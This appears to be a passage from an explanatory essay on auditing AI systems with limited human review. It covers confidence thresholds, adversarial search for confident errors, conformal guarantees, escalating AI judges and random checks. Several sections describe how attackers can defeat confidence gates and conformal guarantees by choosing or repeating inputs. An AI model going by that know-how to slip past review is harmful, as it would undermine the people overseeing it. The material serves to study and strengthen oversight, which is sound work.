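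The ratio of observed to expected errors is also very noisy at high confidence. Among 50 answers with 99% confidence, the expected number of errors is 0.5, so a single error gives a ratio of 2. Even if the classifier is calibrated and the auditor picks at random, the ratio will be 2 or more about 40% of the time, so a high ratio from one small search is weak evidence.

Maurer and Bennette compared four methods on four datasets, with 100 labels for each pool of 1,000 cases. On two datasets, the classifiers were most overconfident at confidence levels just above 65%, and picking the least confident cases did about as well as any other method. On the other two, the overconfidence was at higher confidence levels, and their own method, which rewards finding confident errors spread widely over the data, typically did best. On pictures of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of either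 the least-confident method or the bandit algorithm. The best method depends on the confidence levels at which the classifier is overconfident, which an auditor doesn't know in advance.

They also re-examined a method that Bansal and Weld proposed to stop searches from finding near-copies of the same error. Picking the cases where the model was least confident beat it on all four datasets, even by Bansal and Weld's own measure. That measure rewards finding errors close to cases where the model is confident, whether or not it is confident on the errors themselves.

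### Adversarial Distance search

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) compared five methods on three deliberately flawed image classifiers.

| Task | Flaw | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | No black cats in training | 81% | 81% |
| Male or female face | Trained in colour, tested in greyscale | 98% | 81% |
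| Shoe or other footwear | Trained three times as long as needed | 98% | 94% |

They first applied temperature scaling, so that the search wouldn't just rediscover the usual poor calibration of neural networks. For each classifier they drew 1,000 random pools of 2,000 images, all of which the classifier had put in one class with more than 65% confidence. Each method could request 50 labels per pool. The methods were random choice, picking the least confident images, the bandit algorithm, Bansal and Weld's method, and a new one called Adversarial Distance search. It works as follows:

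1. For each image in the pool, make a heavily altered copy that the classifier labels differently.
2. Move the copy towards the original in small random steps, as long as its label stays different.
3. Measure the average difference per pixel that remains.
4. Subtract the difference that is typical for images with the same confidence.
5. Request labels for the images with the lowest results.

The method requires a person only in the last step. It searches for images whose label changes more easily than the classifier's confidence would suggest. The researchers suspected that the classifier relies on fragile cues in these images, such as treating pale fur as a sign of a cat.

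Picking the least confident images and Bansal and Weld's method found the most errors. On animals and footwear, however, every method except Adversarial Distance search found errors at about the expected rate. Adversarial Distance search found fewer errors than the least-confident method, but more than random choice, which picked images of similar confidence. Its ratio was the highest on all three tasks and reached about 4 on cats and dogs after 20 labels. On faces, the other methods also found nearly twice the expected number, since the switch to greyscale had made the classifier overconfident. (The paper's discussion section attributes the overconfidence to the footwear classifier instead, but the drop in accuracy fits the faces better.)

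The advantage faded quickly, and after 50 labels the ratio on cats and dogs was down to somewhat more than 2. If it was close to 2, and the model was about equally confident about the selected images throughout, then errors appeared among the last 30 labelled images at no more than about the expected rate. Still, most of the early errors were pale dogs or dogs on pale backgrounds, which would point a developer to the missing black cats.

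### Why both sides can claim this result

The least confident images contained more errors per label, which favours uncertainty estimates. The test was also arguably unfair to them, because the pools left out every prediction below 65% confidence, where errors should be most common.

People who favour search can reply that the model's confidence was already low on those errors. Suppose a hospital sends every scan below 80% confidence to a doctor. If an audit finds 15 errors at around 70% confidence, the doctor would have seen them anyway. Another audit labels 50 scans at 95% confidence and finds 5 errors, twice the expected 2.5, all of which would have reached patients. This argument seems right when low-confidence cases already get reviewed. If nobody reviews them, the 15 errors matter more, unless the 5 confident ones are much more harmful.

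The result is also less of a victory for search over uncertainty than it looks, because distance to a changed answer is itself a kind of uncertainty estimate. In a simple two-class linear classifier, the distance contains exactly the same information as the confidence. If the classifier's score for input x is $z = w \cdot x + b$, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{|z|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

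Both depend only on |z|, so two images with the same confidence are equally far from a changed answer, and step 4 would leave zero for every image. In a neural network, images with the same confidence can be at different distances from a changed answer, and Adversarial Distance search uses that difference. It runs an adversarial attack to get a better uncertainty estimate, so it is both an attack-based and an uncertainty-based method.

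Methods that use the same number of labels can need different amounts of computation. Confidence comes with each prediction and requires no extra work, while the attack has to run the classifier many times on every image in the pool. Bennette and colleagues cut the test set of faces to 10,000 images to keep the computation manageable.

Simple rules can provide extra information with far fewer resources, but someone has to think of each rule first. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote short programs that flag suspicious outputs, such as when a car briefly vanishes from a video or when a camera and a laser sensor give different positions for vehicles. In samples of 50 flagged cases per rule, 88 to 100% were real model errors. Some of the errors in traffic video ranked around the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence,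 so a review of uncertain cases would have missed them.

Labels may also differ in quality. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) warns that people may label uncertain cases less reliably, and suggests asking several people or an expert. At three labels per case, a budget of 50 labels covers only 16 cases. The study used three small tabular datasets and one simple model, so it gives reason for caution but doesn't measure how large the problem is for AI audits.

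### How far the comparisons on language models go

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how many confident errors a language model's own uncertainty and adversarial search find with the same budget of human labels. ProEval compared its methods with random selection and other searches on equal numbers of questions, but did not compare them with the tested model's confidence.

The closest comparison is by Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. They tested 17 models that classify computer code, with 200 labels per run and 12 rules for using a score to select inputs, plus random selection. The seven scores included the model's confidence and distance-based surprise, which is high when the model's internal activity on an input is close to that on training examples of a different class. The table shows how many failures the best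 rule for each score typically found.

| Task | Random | Confidence | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two pieces of code do the same thing? | 41 | 83 | 97 |
| Does the code contain maintenance problems? | 80 | 102 | 126 |
| Does the code contain a security flaw? | 77 | 95 | 82 |

Picking the best rule after seeing the results makes both scores look better than they are. Confidence still looks dependable because it beat random selection on every task, though by only about a quarter on the last two. Distance-based surprise won on two tasks but barely beat random selection on security flaws, and it requires access to the training data. Its results on the first task also varied far more across models and runs.

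This result supports using uncertainty estimates to find ordinary failures, but it doesn't settle the dispute over confident ones. Asgari and colleagues count all failures equally and don't report how confident the models were, so nobody can calculate the ratio of found to expected errors. They also didn't include an adversarial search. The models were weak, failing on 20 to 40% of randomly selected cases, and they chose labels instead of writing text.

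*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compared search methods on a language-model agent that handles airline bookings. Each method chose 50 runs from 824 recorded runs of 70 scenarios. A program graded the runs, so the budget limited test runs rather than human labels. Each failure scored 1 to 5 points, depending on how serious it would be. The best method combined features of the scenario, past failures and Thompson sampling, which explores scenarios whose failure rate is still uncertain. It collected 86% of the points available to a method with perfect foresight, compared with 25% for spreading the runs evenly. The gap was smaller in the number of failures found, which was roughly 44 for the best method and 22 for even spreading.

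Unlike the tests of Bayesian red teaming and ProEval, the study also separates the effect of the auditor's uncertainty from that of predicted failure. A simple rule scored each scenario by multiplying its seriousness by its failure rate so far, and chose at random a tenth of the time. With 50 runs, it collected 82% of the available points, the same as Thompson sampling without the scenario features. With 300 runs, Thompson sampling collected 90% and the simple rule 83%. Exploring according to uncertainty therefore helped only once there were enough runs to learn from.

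These scores have a serious weakness for an auditor, because they count repeated failures of the same scenario separately. The average scenario had about 12 recorded runs, so a method could use all 50 of its runs on four or five scenarios and still score well. The agent used GPT-4o, which is long outdated, and the comparison didn't include the agent's own confidence.

Two other studies give mixed evidence on the auditor's uncertainty. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) looked for mistakes by meeting assistants, using 200 questions per search. Choosing the type of question at random instead of strategically cut the search's score from 7.1% to 2.9%, but removing the part that favours rarely tried areas made no statistically significant difference. *Where World Models Break* (2026) tested models that predict how an environment will change. With 64 tests, a search guided by a surrogate's predictions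 and uncertainty reached a set level of failure in 41% of runs, compared with 11% for random search. The paper's own method reached it in 55%, but its lead over the surrogate-guided search could be due to chance.

Larger savings on language models are often for estimating how well a model performs rather than for finding its failures. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) needed 23% fewer labels on average than random sampling to estimate performance equally accurately. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) cut the number of generated answers by 43% to more than 50% on three benchmarks, but gained little on a fourth, where the model refused nearly every harmful request. A method can estimate performance well without finding many failures. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, the two rules that estimated accuracy best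 found barely more failures than random selection.

An auditor also can't tell from the number of failures how many kinds remain undiscovered. Suppose two auditors each run 1,000 random tests and find 40 failures. The first sees four kinds, ten times each, while the second sees 40 kinds, once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. This is zero for the first auditor and 4% for the second.

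*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the auditor checks it and whenever testing stops. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than limits based on the classic estimate. The method can also correct for tests that differ from ordinary use, but only if the auditor knows how the two distributions differ. Most adversarial searches can't provide this information, so an auditor who wants such a limit has to set aside part of the budget for random tests.

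## When uncertainty can decide what people review

Before dividing a budget, an auditor needs to know when a review is worth its cost. Suppose an output has probability p of being wrong, an error would do harm h, and a review costs c and always corrects the error. Accepting the output then costs p × h on average, while reviewing it costs c, so the auditor should review it when

$$p \times h > c.$$

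If every error does a harm of 1, this is the rule Estienne and colleagues use, except that they write γ for c. They trace the approach to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. An auditor who can do only a fixed number of reviews, each taking equal effort, should pick the outputs with the largest p × h.

A confident decision can need review more than an uncertain one if a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a review costs $5, and an agent is 99% confident about a $2,000 refund and 70% confident about a $10 one. If the confidence is accurate, the expected losses are $20 and $3. The auditor should review the $2,000 refund and accept the $10 one, even though a ranking by uncertainty would put the $10 refund first.

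The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the chance of error on the large refund were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $2 and the review would waste money. Estienne and colleagues criticise a popular measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it depends only on how a system ranks its answers. A system that is right 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence can get the same score as one that is right 99% of the time. A ranking is enough only if the number of reviews is fixed and all errors do about the same harm.

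### What the estimate has to satisfy

In the rule, p is the chance that a particular output is wrong, given what the auditor knows about it and how it arrived. A model's reported uncertainty can be used as p only under certain conditions.

The estimate has to be calibrated on the cases now arriving. A model calibrated on last year's requests may not be calibrated on this year's, and calibration on ordinary requests doesn't carry over to an attacker's. The estimate also has to be calibrated within groups of similar cases, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figures.

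An uncertainty estimate based on disagreement needs models that make different errors, and AI judges from different companies often make the same ones. When errors do differ, disagreement can reveal mistakes that resampling a single model would miss. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* found that when a single model keeps giving the same answer, different models disagree more if that answer is wrong.

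Nobody should be optimising against the uncertainty estimate. Attackers do this on purpose, but engineers can also do it by accident. Suppose a program releases an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds 95%, and otherwise tries again. On a question the model can't answer, each attempt might have a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer with confidence above 95%. With up to 20 independent attempts, the program will release a wrong answer about 64% of the time.

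An auditor who can't estimate the harm of each error has to use one average value for h. That works only if errors on confident outputs are no more harmful than other errors. A repeatable error breaks this condition, because an attacker can multiply the harm by resending the request.

### Calibration within groups

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give probabilities far from the true ones for individual cases. This happens when the classifier gives the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ, and they call the resulting loss the grouping loss.

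Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. It is right on 95% of the 800 questions in English and 70% of the 200 in Swahili. The confidence is calibrated overall but wrong for both languages. If the loss is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same confidence:

$$0.8 \times (0.95-0.90)^2 + 0.2 \times (0.70-0.90)^2 = 0.01.$$

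This number can understate the effect on review. Suppose a review costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $5, so that a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%. An auditor who relies on the reported 90% assumes a 10% chance of error and reviews nothing, and the 100 errors cost $500. An auditor who knows about the difference between languages spends $200 reviewing the Swahili answers and accepts 40 errors in English, which cost another $200, for a total of $400.

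Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026) developed ways to estimate both the grouping loss and the "excess decision risk", the extra loss from acting on a model's confidence instead of the true probabilities. In the example, that is the difference of 100. They found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, though less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Their method also identifies groups on which a model is systematically overconfident. When they sent the cases with high excess risk to stronger models, they got higher accuracy at lower cost than competing approaches.

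This is good evidence that an auditor can improve on raw confidence, but finding the groups requires labelled examples, and many of them at high confidence, where errors are rare. An attacker's odd phrasing may also belong to a group with no labelled examples.

### Referring ultrasound scans to doctors

The most favourable evidence for review by uncertainty comes from medicine. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues used 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. An AI read each case first and referred it to a doctor if the AI's certainty was below a threshold. Around 14 doctors had assessed each case, and laboratory analysis of the tissue established the correct diagnosis.

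With a well-chosen threshold, the doctors and the AI together did better than either alone. On images from types of ultrasound machine that the AI hadn't trained on, the combination raised the F1 score by about 4% while using 75% less of the doctors' time. (F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that are right.) None of the seven ways of building the AI was clearly best, and a standard network's confidence was competitive with more elaborate estimates.

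More review was not always better. Past a certain point, referring more patients made the combined system worse, because doctors make mistakes too. If the reviewer's answer replaces the model's and is wrong with probability d, the rule becomes

$$(p-d) \times h > c.$$

Doctors also made more errors on cases where the AI was uncertain, but fewer than the AI did. Where the AI was certain, it was more accurate than the doctors, so p − d was negative and referring those cases did harm on average.

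The best share of patients to refer varied widely. At familiar hospitals, it was 40% for one method and 5% for another. New hospitals and machines required more referrals, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the old data may not suit the new data. They also picked the best threshold after seeing the results, which makes the combined system look somewhat better than it would in a clinic. The study doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker, because nobody was trying to fool the AI.

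### Confidence gates on software agents

Companies want similar thresholds for AI agents. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that an agent that acts on every answer lets all its errors through, while one that sends every answer to a reviewer can work only as fast as the reviewers. A confidence gate is meant to avoid both problems by sending only low-confidence answers to reviewers, but it needs a confidence estimate that separates good answers from bad ones.

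Coding agents have done poorly on this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
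| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is easier to fix than the poor ranking. For GPT, a standard rescaling cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling leaves the ranking almost unchanged, and its AUROC of 0.58 is close to chance. Most of the corrected estimates would probably lie near 35%, so the review rule would select either nearly all changes for review or almost none.

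Estimates made while the agents worked didn't help much either. They fell as the work progressed, but about equally for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% near the end. A supervisor who stopped tasks because the estimates were falling would have stopped successful tasks as well as failing ones.

The three models were also overconfident on many of the same tasks. When they estimated their chances of success before starting, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact numbers are dated, but the study gives a reason not to assume that a gate that works for trivia questions will work for software.

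A simpler signal can do as well as confidence. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested an agent on 134 simulated household tasks, with a rule that asked for help when the agent began repeating itself. Adding a second trigger for reported confidence below 15% raised the number of requests from 230 to 399, but the number of completed tasks stayed at 127. Only seven tasks had failed under the first rule, which left little room for improvement, and the reported confidence was uncalibrated.

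### AI judges that pass on the hard cases

An auditor can test where to set the confidence threshold instead of trusting a model's reported 95%. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this in *Trust or Escalate* for AI judges that decide which of two answers is better. A weak model judges first, and if its confidence is below the threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

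The method sets the threshold using a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human ones and calculates a cautious upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It stops before that limit exceeds the target. For a target of 10%, it allows at most 5 disagreements among 100 accepted verdicts, because 5 already put the upper limit at 9.1% and a sixth would push it above 10%.

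The margin affects how reliably the method reaches its target. On Reddit summaries, the researchers aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method is designed to reach that target in 90% of splits, and it did so in 91%. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen only to meet the target on the labelled sample, reached it in 48%. The researchers' method accepted 56% of the comparisons and left the other 44% for people.

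People may also find those remaining cases hard. On another dataset of chatbot answers, annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on comparisons the system didn't decide, and 90% of the time on those it did. So some of the judges' uncertainty was about questions with no clear answer, where a single reviewer's opinion is worth less.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept more verdicts by making a weaker promise. Their judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and its confidence drops if the order changes its preference. With a target error rate α, they choose the loosest threshold that satisfies

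$$\text{errors} \le \alpha \times \text{accepted verdicts} - 1$$

on the labelled sample. For α = 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, this allows 9 errors instead of 5. Jung and colleagues promise that the target will hold for at least 90% of the labelled samples an auditor might draw, while SCOPE promises only that it holds on average across samples. In tests with a 10% target, its error rate was 9.7 to 9.9%.

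Both methods limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, but they don't identify which ones are wrong. If a system accepts 10,000 verdicts at a 10% target, 1,000 of them can be wrong, and all 1,000 can be on the same kind of question. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers similar guarantees, therefore warns against reading them as certificates of correctness.

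### Why the guarantees lapse when an adversary chooses the inputs

These guarantees are close relatives of conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers and promises that the set will contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
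2. Give each a score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. For a 90% promise, use the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 labelled cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. The new case's score for its right answer brings the total to 100 scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer.

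The proof requires no assumptions about the model, but the labelled cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. An adversary who chooses the new case for its high score violates this condition. The score's rank among the labelled cases' scores is then no longer random, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

An attacker can succeed without altering an input. If the prediction sets miss the right answer in 10% of ordinary cases, an attacker who tries 20 random cases has an 88% chance of finding at least one miss, and can then repeat it. The guarantee still holds for random cases, but it doesn't protect against someone who reuses only the failures.

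Altered inputs are a worse problem. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to images can reduce coverage, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer, to far below the promised level. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when language models saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer, even though the questions were unchanged.

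Even without an adversary, coverage is guaranteed only on average over all cases. Hullman and colleagues note that it can be too high for some groups and too low for others, and that some applied papers wrongly describe it as a guarantee for the individual. No method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data, but with more labels a method can guarantee it for groups named in advance.

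An auditor who reviews only cases where the prediction set contains several answers can miss many errors, even when coverage is high. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain just one answer, and 100 of the 1,000 omit the right answer, so coverage is exactly 90%. If all 100 are among the 400, a quarter of the unreviewed answers are wrong.

Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold using inputs altered by a simulated attack, which helps to the extent that the real attack resembles the simulated one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) keeps a separate threshold for each known type of data and uses a cautious one for unfamiliar inputs. Other methods adjust the threshold as errors are discovered, but errors in accepted outputs are discovered only if someone checks those outputs.

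### Agents that ask for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked how rarely an agent can consult a person and still stay safe. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up.

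The main negative result is that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor always knows a safe action. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, an agent can make both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero over time.

The positive result also assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, the loss from doing in situation x what the mentor would do in situation x′ is at most a constant times the distance between x and x′. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up, uses the same idea. Its agent acts if its situation is close to ones it has asked about and otherwise asks again. This distance from cases a person has already judged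 is closer to an auditor's uncertainty than to a model's confidence in its own answer.

The assumption is reasonable only if the measure of distance captures the differences that change the right action. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse the right action, and an attacker would look for such pairs of instructions.

### Learning from random checks

An auditor who reviews only outputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold never sees errors in the confident ones, so can't discover that the threshold is too high. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, address this with random checks. Their program always asks for help when a score exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, it asks with a small probability μ, finds out whether help makes a difference, and adjusts the threshold.

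Each result gets a weight of one divided by its probability of being checked. If μ is 5%, a missed error found in a random check counts as 20, because it represents itself and about 19 others that nobody checked. Importance weighting in tests of driving agents uses the same principle.

The program is designed to miss less than a chosen share of the cases where help would have made a difference. Its guarantee doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, because the randomness comes from how the program chooses cases to check. It therefore suits changing inputs better than a conformal guarantee does, but it needs a lot of data. With μ at 10% and 95% certainty, keeping the safety margin to 5 percentage points requires about 140,000 cases in which help would have mattered. More random checks would reduce that number but increase requests for help. The guarantee also concerns the long-run share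 of misses, so a very harmful miss counts the same as a trivial one.

In experiments, the error rate settled close to the target. The researchers compared methods on four tasks with three agents, at equal rates of missed help. In all 12 combinations of task and agent, scores that the program learned from earlier results led to fewer requests than letting the agent decide. A version that started from the agent's confidence led to fewer requests in 11 of the 12. Using the agent's confidence alone gave erratic results and sometimes led to far more requests. An auditor who keeps the results of past reviews can therefore train a better estimate than the one the agent supplies.

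### Dividing 1,000 reviews

The worked example from the beginning shows how much work random checks take and what they can reveal. A model gave 9,000 outputs with 99% confidence, of which 90 were wrong, and 1,000 outputs with 70% confidence, of which 300 were wrong. Now suppose a repeatable fault makes another 200 of the confident outputs wrong. The confident group then contains 290 errors, a rate of 3.2% instead of the reported 1%.

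If the auditor spends all 1,000 reviews on the uncertain outputs, people find 300 errors and none of the 200. Moving 300 reviews to randomly chosen confident outputs changes the expected result to

$$700 \times 0.30 + 300 \times \frac{290}{9{,}000} \approx 210 + 10 = 220.$$

The auditor finds 80 fewer errors but sees about 10 among the confident outputs, where the model's confidence implied 3. The auditor raises an alarm if the number of errors among the confident outputs would be unlikely at a true error rate of 1%. The next table shows other divisions.

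| Random checks of confident outputs | Total errors found | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | – | – | 0% |
| 100 | 273 | 4 or more | 2% | 40% |
| 300 | 220 | 7 or more | 3% | 85% |
| 500 | 166 | 10 or more | 3% | 96% |

Whether the alarm is worth missing 80 errors depends on what the auditor does with it. About 7 of the 10 confident errors would come from the fault. If the fault's 200 errors share a cause, a person who reads those 7 together may recognise it, and a fix would then remove all 200 and prevent future ones. If the 200 errors have separate causes, the checks lead to only about 7 corrections, although the auditor still learns that answers given with 99% confidence are right only 97% of the time.

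That knowledge can change the decision for the whole group. If a review costs 2% of the harm from an error, reviewing outputs with a 1% chance of error is a waste, but reviewing all 9,000 is worthwhile if the chance is 3.2%. The auditor could then justify asking for a larger budget.

The auditor also has to weight the results before estimating the overall error rate. People found 220 errors in 1,000 reviews, but this 22% rate is too high for the outputs as a whole because the auditor deliberately over-sampled the uncertain ones. Weighting each error by one divided by its output's chance of selection corrects for this. The plan selected 7 in 10 uncertain outputs, so their 210 errors count as 300. It selected 1 in 30 confident outputs, so their 10 errors also count as 300. The total of 600 is close to the true 590 and gives an error rate of about 6%. The estimate for confident outputs is noisy,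 with a standard deviation of around 90 errors, because each error found counts as 30.

The chances of selection can differ as long as each is known and above zero. An auditor can therefore check one in five payments over $10,000 that the system is confident about and one in fifty smaller ones, then weight the errors found by 5 and 50 respectively. This concentrates the checks where a confident error would do the most harm, and the weighting keeps the estimate from being distorted.

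Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem among confident outputs than among uncertain ones. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct answers, they will report about 6 errors that don't exist in 300 random checks, enough to make a perfectly calibrated model look faulty. In the ultrasound study, doctors were less accurate than the AI on its high-confidence cases. Before raising an alarm, the auditor should confirm each apparent error with stronger evidence, such as a laboratory result, a program's test results or a second expert's opinion.

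### How much to give to adversarial search

Random checks measure common faults well but usually miss rare ones, such as the odd phrasing in the first version of the example. Finding rare faults requires search, and people are needed only to confirm the candidates it produces.

No study appears to have established what share of human reviews should go to searching for repeatable failures, but the auditor can work out a break-even point. Suppose confirming one such failure takes 50 reviews, because most candidates are harmless. Reviewing 50 uncertain outputs instead would correct about 15 errors. If each error does the same harm, searching is the better use of those reviews when the failure would otherwise occur more than 15 times. An attacker can trigger it that often within minutes, but ordinary users who trigger it once in 10,000 requests would take 150,000 requests to reach 15 failures.

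The share of reviews given to search should therefore depend mainly on who can choose the inputs. For an internal tool with a few trusted users, it could be close to zero. For a public system that can move money, a sensible start might be 600 reviews for uncertain outputs, 200 for random checks and 200 for search. In the example, this split would find about 186 ordinary errors and 4 repeatable failures, with a 77% chance of detecting the fault if the alarm threshold is five confident errors. These proportions are a judgement, and the auditor should change them as results come in. If the 200 search reviews confirm nothing, changing the search method may help more than reviewing more of the same candidates.

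AI reviewers can reduce the human work. When Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of only judging whether a change was correct, the share of failed tasks that the agents gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. The cost rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT, the new instructions lowered all estimates about equally, and simple rescaling could have done that better. For Gemini and Claude, they lowered the estimates more on failed tasks, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Bug reports are still more practical than a lower percentage, because a person can check whether the bug is real.
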